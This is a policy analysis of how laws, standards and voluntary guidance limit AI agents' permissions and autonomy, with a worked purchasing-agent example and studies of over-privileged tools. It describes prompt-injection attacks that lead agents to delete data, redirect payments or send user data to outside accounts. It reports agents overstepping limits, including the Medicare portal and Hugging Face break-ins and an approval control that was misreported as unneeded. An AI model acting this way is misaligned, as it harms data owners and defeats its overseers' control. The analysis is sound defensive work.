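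### What the Commission has said about agents

In its answer on agents, the Commission explains how existing rules apply and adds no limits of its own. It points to the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which are already in force, and says developers may have to build in safeguards to comply. The bans prohibit certain uses and effects of an agent regardless of its tools or permissions, so an agent with far too many permissions could still comply.

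Agents that interact with people also have to meet transparency rules that took effect on 2 August 2026. The provider has to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide from the AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, reports that the Commission's guidance on these rules names agents as examples. If the mail assistant corresponds with strangers, it may have to disclose that it is AI, but it can keep its permission to write to them.

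The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". The AI Office has sought bids for technical help, including with evaluating agents' safety and security. That work might produce a more definite standard for autonomy. For now, the Commission's answer is mostly to refer model providers to the code of practice, including its passages on tool access and autonomy.

### OWASP's AI Exchange and the draft cybersecurity standard

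OWASP has a much stronger connection to the technical standard that will support Article 15. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, are writing it at the Commission's request. The current draft is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission made no such request for EN 304 223, the European standard based on the UK code.

OWASP contributed through the AI Exchange, its catalog of AI threats and controls. Rob van der Veer, the Exchange's founder, was already a Dutch representative in the working group on AI cybersecurity and had been bringing material to the group. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, van der Veer (2024) told OWASP's board that some participants had not taken OWASP seriously because it was not an official standards body. That year CEN and CENELEC accepted OWASP as a liaison organization. For about $700 a year per working group,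 OWASP could see drafts, attend meetings and submit text.

OWASP's *AI Security Overview* says the contribution to the AI Act standards was 50 pages long and that EU member states elected van der Veer co-editor. The Exchange also credits 17 contributors, one of them from OpenAI, with reviewing the standard in summer 2026. Van der Veer went further in slides from 2024, where he claimed that the European committee had adopted the Exchange's content "verbatim".

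The evidence that OWASP took part is good, but it comes from people with an interest in OWASP's reputation. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told the board in February 2025 that an earlier draft had gone out for consultation, and proposed a press campaign about OWASP leading the way. The draft of May 2026 is only about 55 pages, including annexes. Either OWASP wrote nearly all of it or, more probably, the working group cut and rewrote much of what it received.

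It is hard to tell whether the draft borrowed from the Exchange. The Exchange lets anyone reuse its text without credit, so a missing citation would not rule out borrowing. The draft's main structure is not evidence of borrowing, because it comes from Article 15. That article is the source of both the draft's categories of attack (data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws) and the steps it asks providers to take against them (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control).

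The heading "Control - Impact limitation" in the part on model poisoning is a better clue. The Exchange uses "impact limitation" for controls that assume someone can mislead the model, including human oversight and "least model privilege". A two-word match would be weak evidence alone, but together with van der Veer's role as co-editor, it justifies the grade "shared wording" for the general idea of limiting damage.

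That grade does not cover excessive agency, which a different OWASP project defines in its LLM list. The Exchange does give similar advice to that list. It calls least model privilege a key control for agents and warns developers not to leave access control to the model.

The draft's scope makes it unclear how much of that advice the standard can include. CEN and CENELEC confine the draft to "AI-specific" cybersecurity and leave conventional security to other standards. A read-only login for an agent could fall under either. It is an ordinary mail server setting, but developers need it because a language model can treat planted text as instructions. The draft also leaves requirements on human oversight to other documents. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its section on threats to generative AI is about a page long, while data poisoning gets more than two.

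The draft has no legal effect so far. It went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and its online catalog entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists it as "Not Harmonized". CEN and CENELEC still have to approve a final text, and the Commission then has to cite it in the Official Journal. After that, if a company followed the standard, its system would be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements the standard covers. The presumption would not extend to human oversight under Article 14.

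The presumption would matter only for high-risk systems, and only once Article 15 applies. Other developers could follow the standard voluntarily. The draft also lets providers replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure if they justify the choice in their technical documentation. If the final standard includes restrictions on an agent's permissions, an inspector may judge the provider's reasons for an exception instead of testing the agent against a fixed limit.

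## Other routes to legal force through purchasing, supervision, national rules and lawsuits

None of the guidance written specifically for AI agents sets a limit that private companies in general must obey. Some older rules restrict access to computer systems and carry penalties, but their drafters mostly had human staff in mind. Whether such a rule covers an agent can depend on what the rule means by "user".

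### Government purchasing

A government can put conditions in its contracts that it has not imposed by law. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025.

The first, M-25-21, covers agencies' own use of AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The agency must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it and provide suitable human oversight. It must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these requirements and has no waiver. That is a real consequence, but "suitable" oversight is not a testable condition, so an agency could let an agent act without anyone's approval and still comply, as long as it had judged the oversight adequate.

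The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI, mainly who owns the data, whether a vendor may train on it, and how to avoid dependence on one supplier. It sets no limit on an agent's tools, permissions or autonomy.

OMB added a third memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025 to implement an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". Contracts for large language models must require truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and the order makes a vendor pay to remove its model if the agency ends the contract over a breach. This financial penalty applies only to what models say, though the government could have written a similar clause about agents' permissions.

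#### Older contract clauses

A 2016 contract clause does more to limit agents, although it never mentions AI. The clause, long numbered FAR 52.204-21, applies to contractors' systems that hold nonpublic information about a federal contract. Contractors must give access only to authorized users, "processes acting on behalf of authorized users" and devices, and only for the types of transactions and functions that authorized users may carry out.

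The clause covers AI agents in wording similar to that of AC-6, NIST's least-privilege control. But it only limits an agent to what users are allowed to do. OWASP's mail assistant could log in with its user's full rights and still comply, because the user is allowed to send mail.

Defense contractors that handle certain sensitive information have a stricter rule. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires them to follow NIST's SP 800-171, a set of security requirements. Requirement 3.1.5 is least privilege, which NIST's explanation applies to processes as well as users.

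| Question | Least privilege for a defense contractor's agent |
| --- | --- |
| Who has to comply? | Contractors whose systems hold the protected information |
| Does the verb require it? | Yes, through the contract |
| Can anyone test the agent against it? | Partly; the contractor defines the task |
| Who checks? | The contractor itself, the Defense Department or an outside assessor, depending on the contract |
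| What legal consequence follows a breach? | Loss of the contract, or damages and penalties for a false claim of compliance |

This comes closer to a binding criterion for private companies than anything in the agencies' guidance on agents, but in practice it may still miss the mail assistant. Under NIST's assessment guide, assessors look at privileged accounts and security functions, such as creating accounts or changing access rules. Sending email involves neither, so an assessor could follow the guide without ever asking why the assistant can send it. An agent that administers a network would get much closer scrutiny.

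In May 2025 the defense company Raytheon and a firm that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had broken cybersecurity requirements in its contracts. The case did not involve AI agents, but the same law would apply to a contractor that falsely claimed its agents met the access rules.

#### Canada's rule for its own decisions

Canada sets a clearer limit on the autonomy of its own government's systems. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a benefit. A department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where effects are severe or hard to reverse.

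An agent that rejected applications at the higher levels without a person's decision would plainly break the rule. Inspectors might disagree, though, about whether an official who approved hundreds of rejections a day had really made those decisions. The department also fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has some influence over which level applies.

The directive binds federal departments, not companies. A breach can lead to corrective measures within government but not a fine, and someone challenging a decision in court could cite the breach. The directive passes the first four questions and partly passes the fifth. It covers only decisions about people, so it would not require a person to approve an agent's purchases of office supplies.

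### Financial supervision and whether an agent is a "user"

Financial rules are a promising place to look for limits on agents because supervisors can inspect banks' and insurers' systems and punish the companies. Of these rules, New York's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, comes closest to setting such limits. It applies to companies licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services, including many large banks and insurers.

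Section 500.7 requires each company to limit "user access privileges" on systems that give access to nonpublic information. Users may have only the privileges "necessary to perform the user's job". The company must review all privileges at least once a year and remove access that is no longer necessary. The department can fine companies that do not comply. In 2023 the lender OneMain paid $4.25 million over failings that included poor management of access privileges.

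If an AI agent counts as a user, this rule requires least privilege for it and carries a penalty for violations. The regulation does not define "user" alone, but it defines an "authorized user" as an "employee, contractor, agent or other person" who takes part in the business and has permission to use its systems. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts for another, and the phrase "or other person" suggests that software does not qualify.

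On the other hand, Part 500's definition of a privileged account includes service accounts, which software uses to log in. An AI agent that can change other accounts or reconfigure systems would therefore probably use a privileged account, and the company must limit what such accounts can do. But Part 500 sets that limit, too, by what "the user's job" requires.

The two readings lead to different results. Suppose an insurance company gives a claims manager an agent that summarizes files. If the agent counts as a user, it should not be able to approve claims, because its job is to summarize. If only the manager counts, the agent may arguably do whatever the manager's job requires, including approving claims. The second reading seems closer to the text, though the first seems closer to its purpose. The department sent companies a letter about AI risks in October 2024 but said the letter imposed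 no new requirements, so the question remained unsettled.

Some other rules and standards avoid the problem by covering software explicitly. The US health privacy rules under HIPAA, written in 2003, require hospitals and insurers to restrict access to electronic health records to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights. PCI DSS, a security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data, separately requires that application and system accounts have only the privileges the application needs to work.

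| Rule | Whose access it limits | Does it cover an AI agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal contract clause, 52.204-21 | Authorized users, processes acting for them, and devices | Yes, but only up to what users may do |
| New York Part 500 | Users | Unclear |
| HIPAA security rule | Persons and software programs | Yes, but this clause does not say how much access to grant |
| PCI DSS, requirement 7.2.5 | Application and system accounts | Yes, if the agent has its own account |

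The PCI DSS requirement most closely matches OWASP's excessive permissions. PCI DSS is a private standard, so a business that breaks it answers to its bank and the card companies rather than a regulator. Like all the others, the requirement leaves the business to define what the application is for.

#### Singapore's banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions on 13 November 2025. The draft covers AI agents along with other kinds of AI. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, and apply controls to match, including human oversight. These ratings are factors to weigh, as in Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, and the draft sets no fixed limit on an agent's autonomy.

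MAS distinguishes its guidelines from its notices. Breaching a guideline is not an offense and brings no civil penalty, though MAS may consider the breach when it assesses how risky an institution is. A bank therefore has a good reason to follow the AI guidelines, but they set no legally binding limits on its agents.

MAS's notices are binding, and one on cyber hygiene requires institutions to protect every administrative account on a critical system from unauthorized use. This would help if an attacker took over an agent's account, but not if the institution had authorized the agent to do too much. MAS recommends least privilege in its 2021 guidelines on technology risk, but breaching those guidelines carries no penalty. The passage also refers to access for "staff", so, as in New York, it may not cover agents.

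### National laws

Data protection law contains some of the clearest limits on autonomy. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. Article 22 partly fills the gap left by the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, because a company whose agent rejects job applicants without human involvement may already be breaking the law.

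The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, a law allows the decision, or the decision is necessary for a contract. In cases of consent or contract, the company must still let the person ask for a human to step in. Where none of these exceptions applies, Article 22 passes all five questions, and violations can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. China's Personal Information Protection Law similarly lets people refuse a decision with a major effect on their rights if an automated system made it alone.

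Both rules protect the person an agent makes a decision about. They don't protect someone whose files the agent deletes, and neither would stop the mail assistant from sending mail.

#### China and South Korea

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public. The duties they impose mostly concern content, training data and users' information. The measures do not cover a company that uses an agent only internally, and they do not limit which tools a model may call in a public service.

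The prefix on a Chinese national standard shows whether it is mandatory. GB 45438-2025, on labeling AI-generated content, is mandatory. The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services, marks it as recommended, but a reader who saw it called only a "national standard" in an English summary could easily mistake it for a legal requirement. It deals mainly with training data and harmful output, and neither standard limits an agent's permissions.

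South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU, it defines an AI system partly by its "various levels" of autonomy, but it sets no limits for any level. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, for example in hiring or lending, must manage risks and have people supervise the system. The science ministry can investigate violations and order companies to correct them. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), although the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Supervision is legally required, but the act does not specify which actions need a person's approval.

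#### US states

Two California laws that matter for agents took effect on 1 January 2026. One of them, SB 53, applies to companies that train the most powerful models. The largest of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". OWASP's lists could well count as best practices, which would give practitioners' work a place in a legally required document.

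SB 53 gives limits on agents only a weak place in law, because the company decides which practices to use and how. But it also requires the company to comply with its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Much as under the EU code's safety frameworks, a specific limit on agents becomes enforceable only if the company chooses to write one, although SB 53 at least makes the framework public.

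The other law, AB 316, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still use other defenses, including that the harm was not foreseeable. AB 316 sets no limit on agents, but removing this defense makes excessive autonomy more expensive for a company that loses in court.

#### Australia after the Medicare breach

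In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tougher rules.

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, one of which would have required developers and deployers to make human control or intervention possible. It stepped back from mandatory rules in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relied mainly on existing laws. The 2024 proposal would have been closer to Article 14 of the EU AI Act than to a limit on permissions, because a person's ability to intervene doesn't limit what the agent can access in the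 meantime.

The breach also exposed a limit of Australia's security manual. Its controls on excessive agency apply to organizations that run agents on their own systems. When someone else's agent arrives from outside, a department can only defend against it as it would against any intruder. A rule for the developer would have to come from legislation. A duty to report such incidents quickly would address the three-month silence, but a law that restricts agents would also need to set a condition developers must meet before running one.

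### The California suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents involving its agents. If a court used published guidance to decide what a careful company should have done, that voluntary guidance could gain some legal force without a new law.

The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases the case against OpenAI on what the company knew and promised, and cites no security guidance from OWASP, NIST or anyone else. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies.

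*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. Neither claim is for negligence, where arguments about the standard of care usually arise, and none of the listed claims rests on SB 53.

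Guidance could still come in as evidence. One claim is that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk. A judge would need something to compare OpenAI's safeguards against, and the cybersecurity agencies' joint guidance or OWASP's lists would be obvious candidates. OpenAI could answer that these are voluntary and that other companies do not follow them either. American courts have long been wary of the second argument. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, an appeals court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. That was a negligence case, so it would help California only by analogy.

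Other companies may have similar practices. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) notes that nonprofits that evaluate AI, such as METR, have told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. Practitioners and Singapore's framework both advise against relying on prompts in this way. In OpenAI's defense, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

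#### What a court could order

The financial penalties look small for a company of OpenAI's size. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Vinyas gives the civil penalty as $2,500 per violation for each entity, so 80 violations by one entity would cost $200,000. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from unfair competition.

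An injunction would matter much more for agents. A judge could order OpenAI, for example, never to test a model's hacking ability on a computer that can reach the internet. That order would satisfy all five questions, because it would name the company, forbid something definite, and let the court punish disobedience as contempt. It would bind only OpenAI, though other developers would surely read it.

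The state has not asked for anything so precise. Vinyas calls the requested injunction "somewhat underspecified" and contrasts it with the requests of other states that have sued OpenAI, which range from disclosure of incidents to a halt on developing or evaluating new models until outside experts have verified the guardrails. A final order may also take years. Garrett Baker, in a reply to Vinyas, doubted the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless California asks for a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant before trial.

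#### The suit by advocacy groups

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, quoting their leaders on the dangers of AI. It argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems.

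This argument is hard to reconcile with the practitioners' approach. OWASP also assumes that nobody can make a model fully reliable, but it concludes that developers should restrict what the model can reach, whereas the nonprofits conclude that the companies should stop developing new models. If the nonprofits won, the order would be far stricter than any limit on permissions, and compliance would be easy to test. But it would apply only to the development of new models, so a business could still give an existing model too many tools.

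Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about, a requirement the Unfair Competition Law places on private plaintiffs.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred making agreements with companies to imposing new duties on them. On 29 September 2026 it published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describe the commitments as voluntary and list six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight.

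The accord had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force in early December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company then agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Each also agreed to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

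The standards are internal, so each company appears to set its own rather than meet a common minimum. They apply to whatever the roadmap covers, and the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) gives cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. The best hint about agents is in a summary in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which mentions "protections against unintended system access". That could mean limits on what an agent can reach, which would be close to bounded tool access, but it could also mean better sandboxes for testing or keeping outsiders away from the models. The newspaper labels the summary as AI-generated, so its exact wording should not carry much weight.

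| Question | Minimum internal standards under the accord |
| --- | --- |
| Who has to comply? | Nobody by law; six companies have promised to |
| Does the verb require it? | No; the commitments are voluntary |
| Can anyone test the agent against it? | Only if a company writes a definite limit into its standards |
| Who checks? | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its own board |
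| What legal consequence follows a breach? | None under the accord |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding", and the table supports this. Outside auditors could still be useful if they test agents' permissions instead of only reviewing paperwork, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

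The accord could gain some legal force through laws against deceiving the public. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company promised safeguards it did not have. If a signatory announces that its agents can reach only approved systems, and an auditor or attorney general later finds otherwise, the announcement could become evidence against the signatory. That risk gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep the published standards vague.

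## One purchasing agent tested against the documents

OWASP's mail assistant has one tool and one obvious surplus function, but most company agents are more complicated. Companies typically choose an agent's tools when they set it up, and the agent then has all of them for every task, according to *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent to pay invoices that a manager has already approved. The agent has six tools, which together let it perform 20 operations.

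| Tool | Needed to pay approved invoices | Not needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices | List invoices; read an invoice; mark an invoice as paid | Approve an invoice |
| Purchase orders | Read an order | Create an order; cancel an order |
| Supplier records | Read a record | Add a supplier; change bank details; delete a supplier |
| Payments | Send a payment; check a payment's status | Download bank statements |
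| Email | None | Read a message; send a message; delete a message |
| Contracts | None | Read a contract; edit a contract; delete a contract |

The agent needs seven of these 20 operations, so 13 are excess. The software requires a manager's approval before the agent creates or cancels an order, edits a contract or deletes anything. It does not require approval for three other operations the company considers high-impact: approving an invoice, changing a supplier's bank details and sending a payment. All six tools log in through the head of purchasing's account, which can carry out all 20 operations and pay any amount to any bank account.

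### Sorting the faults

The 13 surplus operations count as excessive functionality. Six belong to the email and contract tools, which the company can disconnect. The other seven are in tools the agent needs, so the company would have to find or build narrower versions of those tools.

The login is a case of excessive permissions, and trimming the tools would not fix it. Sending a payment is one of the seven necessary operations, but this login lets the agent send any sum to anyone, which a count of operations doesn't show. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to cover the details of each call, such as the recipient and the amount, as well as the choice of tools. The company could have its payment system reject any payment that does not match an approved invoice and the bank account on record.

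The three unattended operations are excessive autonomy. Removing the surplus functions would eliminate two of them, because an agent that only pays approved invoices doesn't need to approve invoices or change bank details. Sending a payment would still need a person's approval, or at least a cap.

A common fraud shows how the faults combine. Someone poses as a supplier and emails the company "new" bank details. The agent reads the message, updates the record and pays the next approved invoice to the fraudster. Without the email tool, the agent would never see the message. Planted text in an invoice could still reach it, but the agent would have no function for changing the record.

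### What each document would change

The table assumes that the manufacturer is a private company with no government contracts, except where the last column mentions a government.

| Document | Faults addressed | Change to the agent | Can anyone test it? | Who could compel the change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six agencies' joint guidance | Permissions and autonomy; functionality only in part | Narrow the login; require approval before high-impact actions | Only after the company defines the task and "high-impact" | A customer, by contract |
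| Australia's security manual | All three | Remove the 13 operations; narrow the login; require approval | Tools and permissions, once a purpose is on record | The Australian government, for its own departments and suppliers |
| UK Code and EN 304 223 | Permissions | Narrow the login to what the agent's function requires | Once the company documents that function | A customer, by contract |
| IMDA's framework | All three | Remove unneeded tools; narrow the login; consider approval before payments | Approval before payments, yes; the rest once the task is in writing | A customer, by contract |
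| Singapore's security addendum | Permissions and autonomy | Trace untrusted text as far as the payment tool and add controls on that path | No; the company picks the controls | A customer, by contract |
| NIST SP 800-53 (AC-6 and CM-7) | Functionality and permissions | Remove the 13 operations; narrow the login | Once the organization defines the task | US federal agencies, for their own systems and by contract |
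| NIST Generative AI Profile | None | None; it suggests testing for prompt injection | Not applicable | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | None | None; the model's provider tests the model with similar tools | Not applicable | The AI Office, but only against the model's provider |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | None; paying invoices is not a high-risk use | None | Not applicable | Nobody, for this agent |

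No regulator could use any of these texts to make this manufacturer remove a single operation.

The joint guidance is stricter than its row in the table suggests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would rule out this agent altogether.

The documents also differ on which operations need approval. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications, and this agent can send email unattended, so an organization that followed those examples would add email to the manufacturer's list as a fourth operation. The manufacturer could reply that it does not consider an email to a supplier high-impact, and nothing in the framework would settle the disagreement.

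### The same agent with a broader job description

Suppose an auditor objects to the 13 surplus operations, and the company responds by rewriting the agent's task as "managing suppliers", which includes paying them. That makes five more operations necessary: adding a supplier, changing bank details, reading email, sending email and reading contracts.

| Task as written | Operations needed | Excess | High-impact operations still unattended once the excess is gone |
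| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying approved invoices | 7 | 13 | Sending a payment |
| Managing suppliers | 12 | 8 | Sending a payment; changing bank details |

The eight that remain excess are approving an invoice, creating or cancelling an order, deleting a supplier, downloading bank statements, deleting email, and editing or deleting a contract. The software has not changed, but five faults now count as requirements. The fraudulent email now works even after the company removes everything the auditor can call unnecessary, and only human approval or a separate check on new bank details would stop it.

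An auditor who has only the phrase "minimum necessary" is therefore mostly auditing a sentence the company wrote. That sentence is more useful if the company wrote it before choosing the tools and named the operations rather than a department's general function.

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that whether a skill's actions are excessive also depends on the task. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. One skill for analyzing code repositories collects details of the user's computer and sends a report to an outside address. This is fine if the user asked for a synchronized report, but excessive if they only wanted a local summary of recent changes.

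#### When even a fixed task has no single minimum

Specifying a task in writing doesn't always determine a single minimum set of permissions for it. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this using Microsoft's and Google's published tables of which permissions allow which operations. Xu generated tasks from the tables, then listed every set of permissions that was sufficient for each task and could not be replaced by a strictly smaller one. If two such sets remain and neither contains the other, the task has no single minimum.

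This happened in 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office software, but in only 3.2% of comparable Google tasks. An agent that needs to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can hold either a permission covering 286 operations, some of which write data, in 10 services, or a read-only permission covering 565 operations in 27 services. Which permission is smaller depends on whether the company worries more about damage or leaks. The tasks came from the tables rather than from working agents, so the percentages do not measure how often a company would meet the problem.

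A rule could avoid this by forbidding any permission the agent doesn't need to do its job. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for the instruction files that coding agents read. The software runs a task with all the permissions a file requests, then again with one blocked. If both results pass the same functional tests, the blocked permission was unnecessary for that task. The method flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents per file.

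An auditor could test the purchasing agent in a similar way by blocking the email tool and running a month of sample invoices. But a month of samples might not include an operation that the agent needs only at year-end. And if two permissions can each do the same job, either one would appear removable when blocked alone, though the agent has to keep one of them. Shi and colleagues also require that someone write the functional tests independently of the file under inspection. At the manufacturer, whoever wants the agent to have email access should therefore not decide what counts as a completed payment.

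### Measurements of excess permissions

Published measurements mostly cover the public components that people connect to agents, not agents running inside companies. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest figure in *MAP*, a study of MCP servers that connect agents to databases. Among 10,862 servers in two public collections, they found 272 that used SQL databases and obtained the code of 254. They compared the database access requested in each server's setup instructions with the operations visible in its code, using three levels (reading, writing and administration).

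In 207 of the 254 (81.5%), the instructions requested a higher level than the code used. Forty-seven explicitly requested root, superuser or "all privileges", and 31 of those contained only commands to read or add data. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account, although the server only read three tables of metadata. In a demonstration by Ma and colleagues, planted text caused a supposedly read-only analytics server to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database accepted the command because the login allowed it.

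The 81.5% could be wrong in either direction. Some servers let the model compose its own queries, so their code may understate what they do. But the three levels are too broad to show when a server that needs one table can read them all. Administrators may also ignore the instructions and set up a narrower login, so the figure describes what developers recommend rather than what companies grant.

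Wu and colleagues measured behavior instead. They collected 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces, used a language model to find suspicious actions, and replayed generated tasks with those actions removed. They confirmed that 6,590 skills (9.6%) did something the task did not authorize or need. In a manual check of 300 of these findings, about 94% were correct. One skill, meant to chart a user's work sessions, also sent the report and the user's command history to an outside Telegram account. The 9.6% is much lower than the 81.5% partly because it counts only skills that did something excessive, while the 81.5% counts database servers that merely requested excessive access.

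Other figures are easy to over-read. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analyzed 2,562 MCP applications and found network functions in 1,438 and system functions in 1,237, but an application that uses the network may well need that access. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) identified 94 skills that requested permissions far beyond their stated function. But a skill's requests are poor evidence of its access, because the field that lists its permissions restricts nothing. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that a skill can reach far more than it lists, whereas older systems such as Android blocked an app from using what it had not requested. An auditor who read only the purchasing agent's declared permissions could miss most of the 13 surplus operations.

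Excess access also matters because models use it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that telling larger models how powerful each tool is cut premature choices of powerful tools by half to two-thirds. But most models then moved to more powerful tools after trying the ordinary ones, so the study concludes that enforcement is still necessary.

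### Arguments for a binding criterion

The arguments on both sides come mostly from people discussing engineering or voluntary guidance, not a proposed law.

Schwab and colleagues' point about incident reporting, that nobody can enforce a duty until someone defines it exactly, arguably applies to permissions too. The manufacturer could read every document in the table and still not know whether its agent may pay €50,000 unattended. A rule that stated an amount would answer the question and treat competitors alike.

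Compliance could also be fairly easy to check. With a year of the tool-call logs that CrowdStrike wanted Singapore to recommend, an inspector could list every operation the purchasing agent had used and ask why it still had access to the others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs are so large and repetitive that useful signals are hard to extract, but this is mainly a problem with recording a model's reasoning. A list of payments and changes to bank details is much shorter, and accountants already work with such lists.

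Inspectors would still have to test the controls themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's assistant Claude was set to require approval before drafting an email, but a logged request indicated that no approval was required. An inspector who checked only the settings page would have recorded a working control.

The third argument is based on incidents. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the vendor Token Security, in which 65% of enterprises reported incidents related to AI agents in the previous 12 months and 82% had agents they had not known about. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) provides better evidence that narrow permissions would help. It reports a controlled experiment that replayed the same out-of-scope requests under different credentials. Of the sampled requests, 1,649 were carried out under broad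 credentials and none under the three kinds of narrow credentials.

Losses from incidents do not by themselves justify a law. If the purchasing agent pays a fraudster, the manufacturer loses the money, so it already has a good reason to fix the login. The case for a law is stronger when other people bear the loss, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Arguments against a binding criterion, and replies

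IMDA gives the best-known reason for caution when it calls agents a "fast-developing space" in which best practices will change. It also notes that most authorization systems use fixed permissions, while agents may need permissions that vary with the task and the risk. A statute that required today's technique could soon be obsolete, but a rule can set the result and leave the technique open. For example, "No payment to a changed bank account until a person has confirmed the change" does not depend on the model or the protocol. The principle of least privilege has lasted since 1975.

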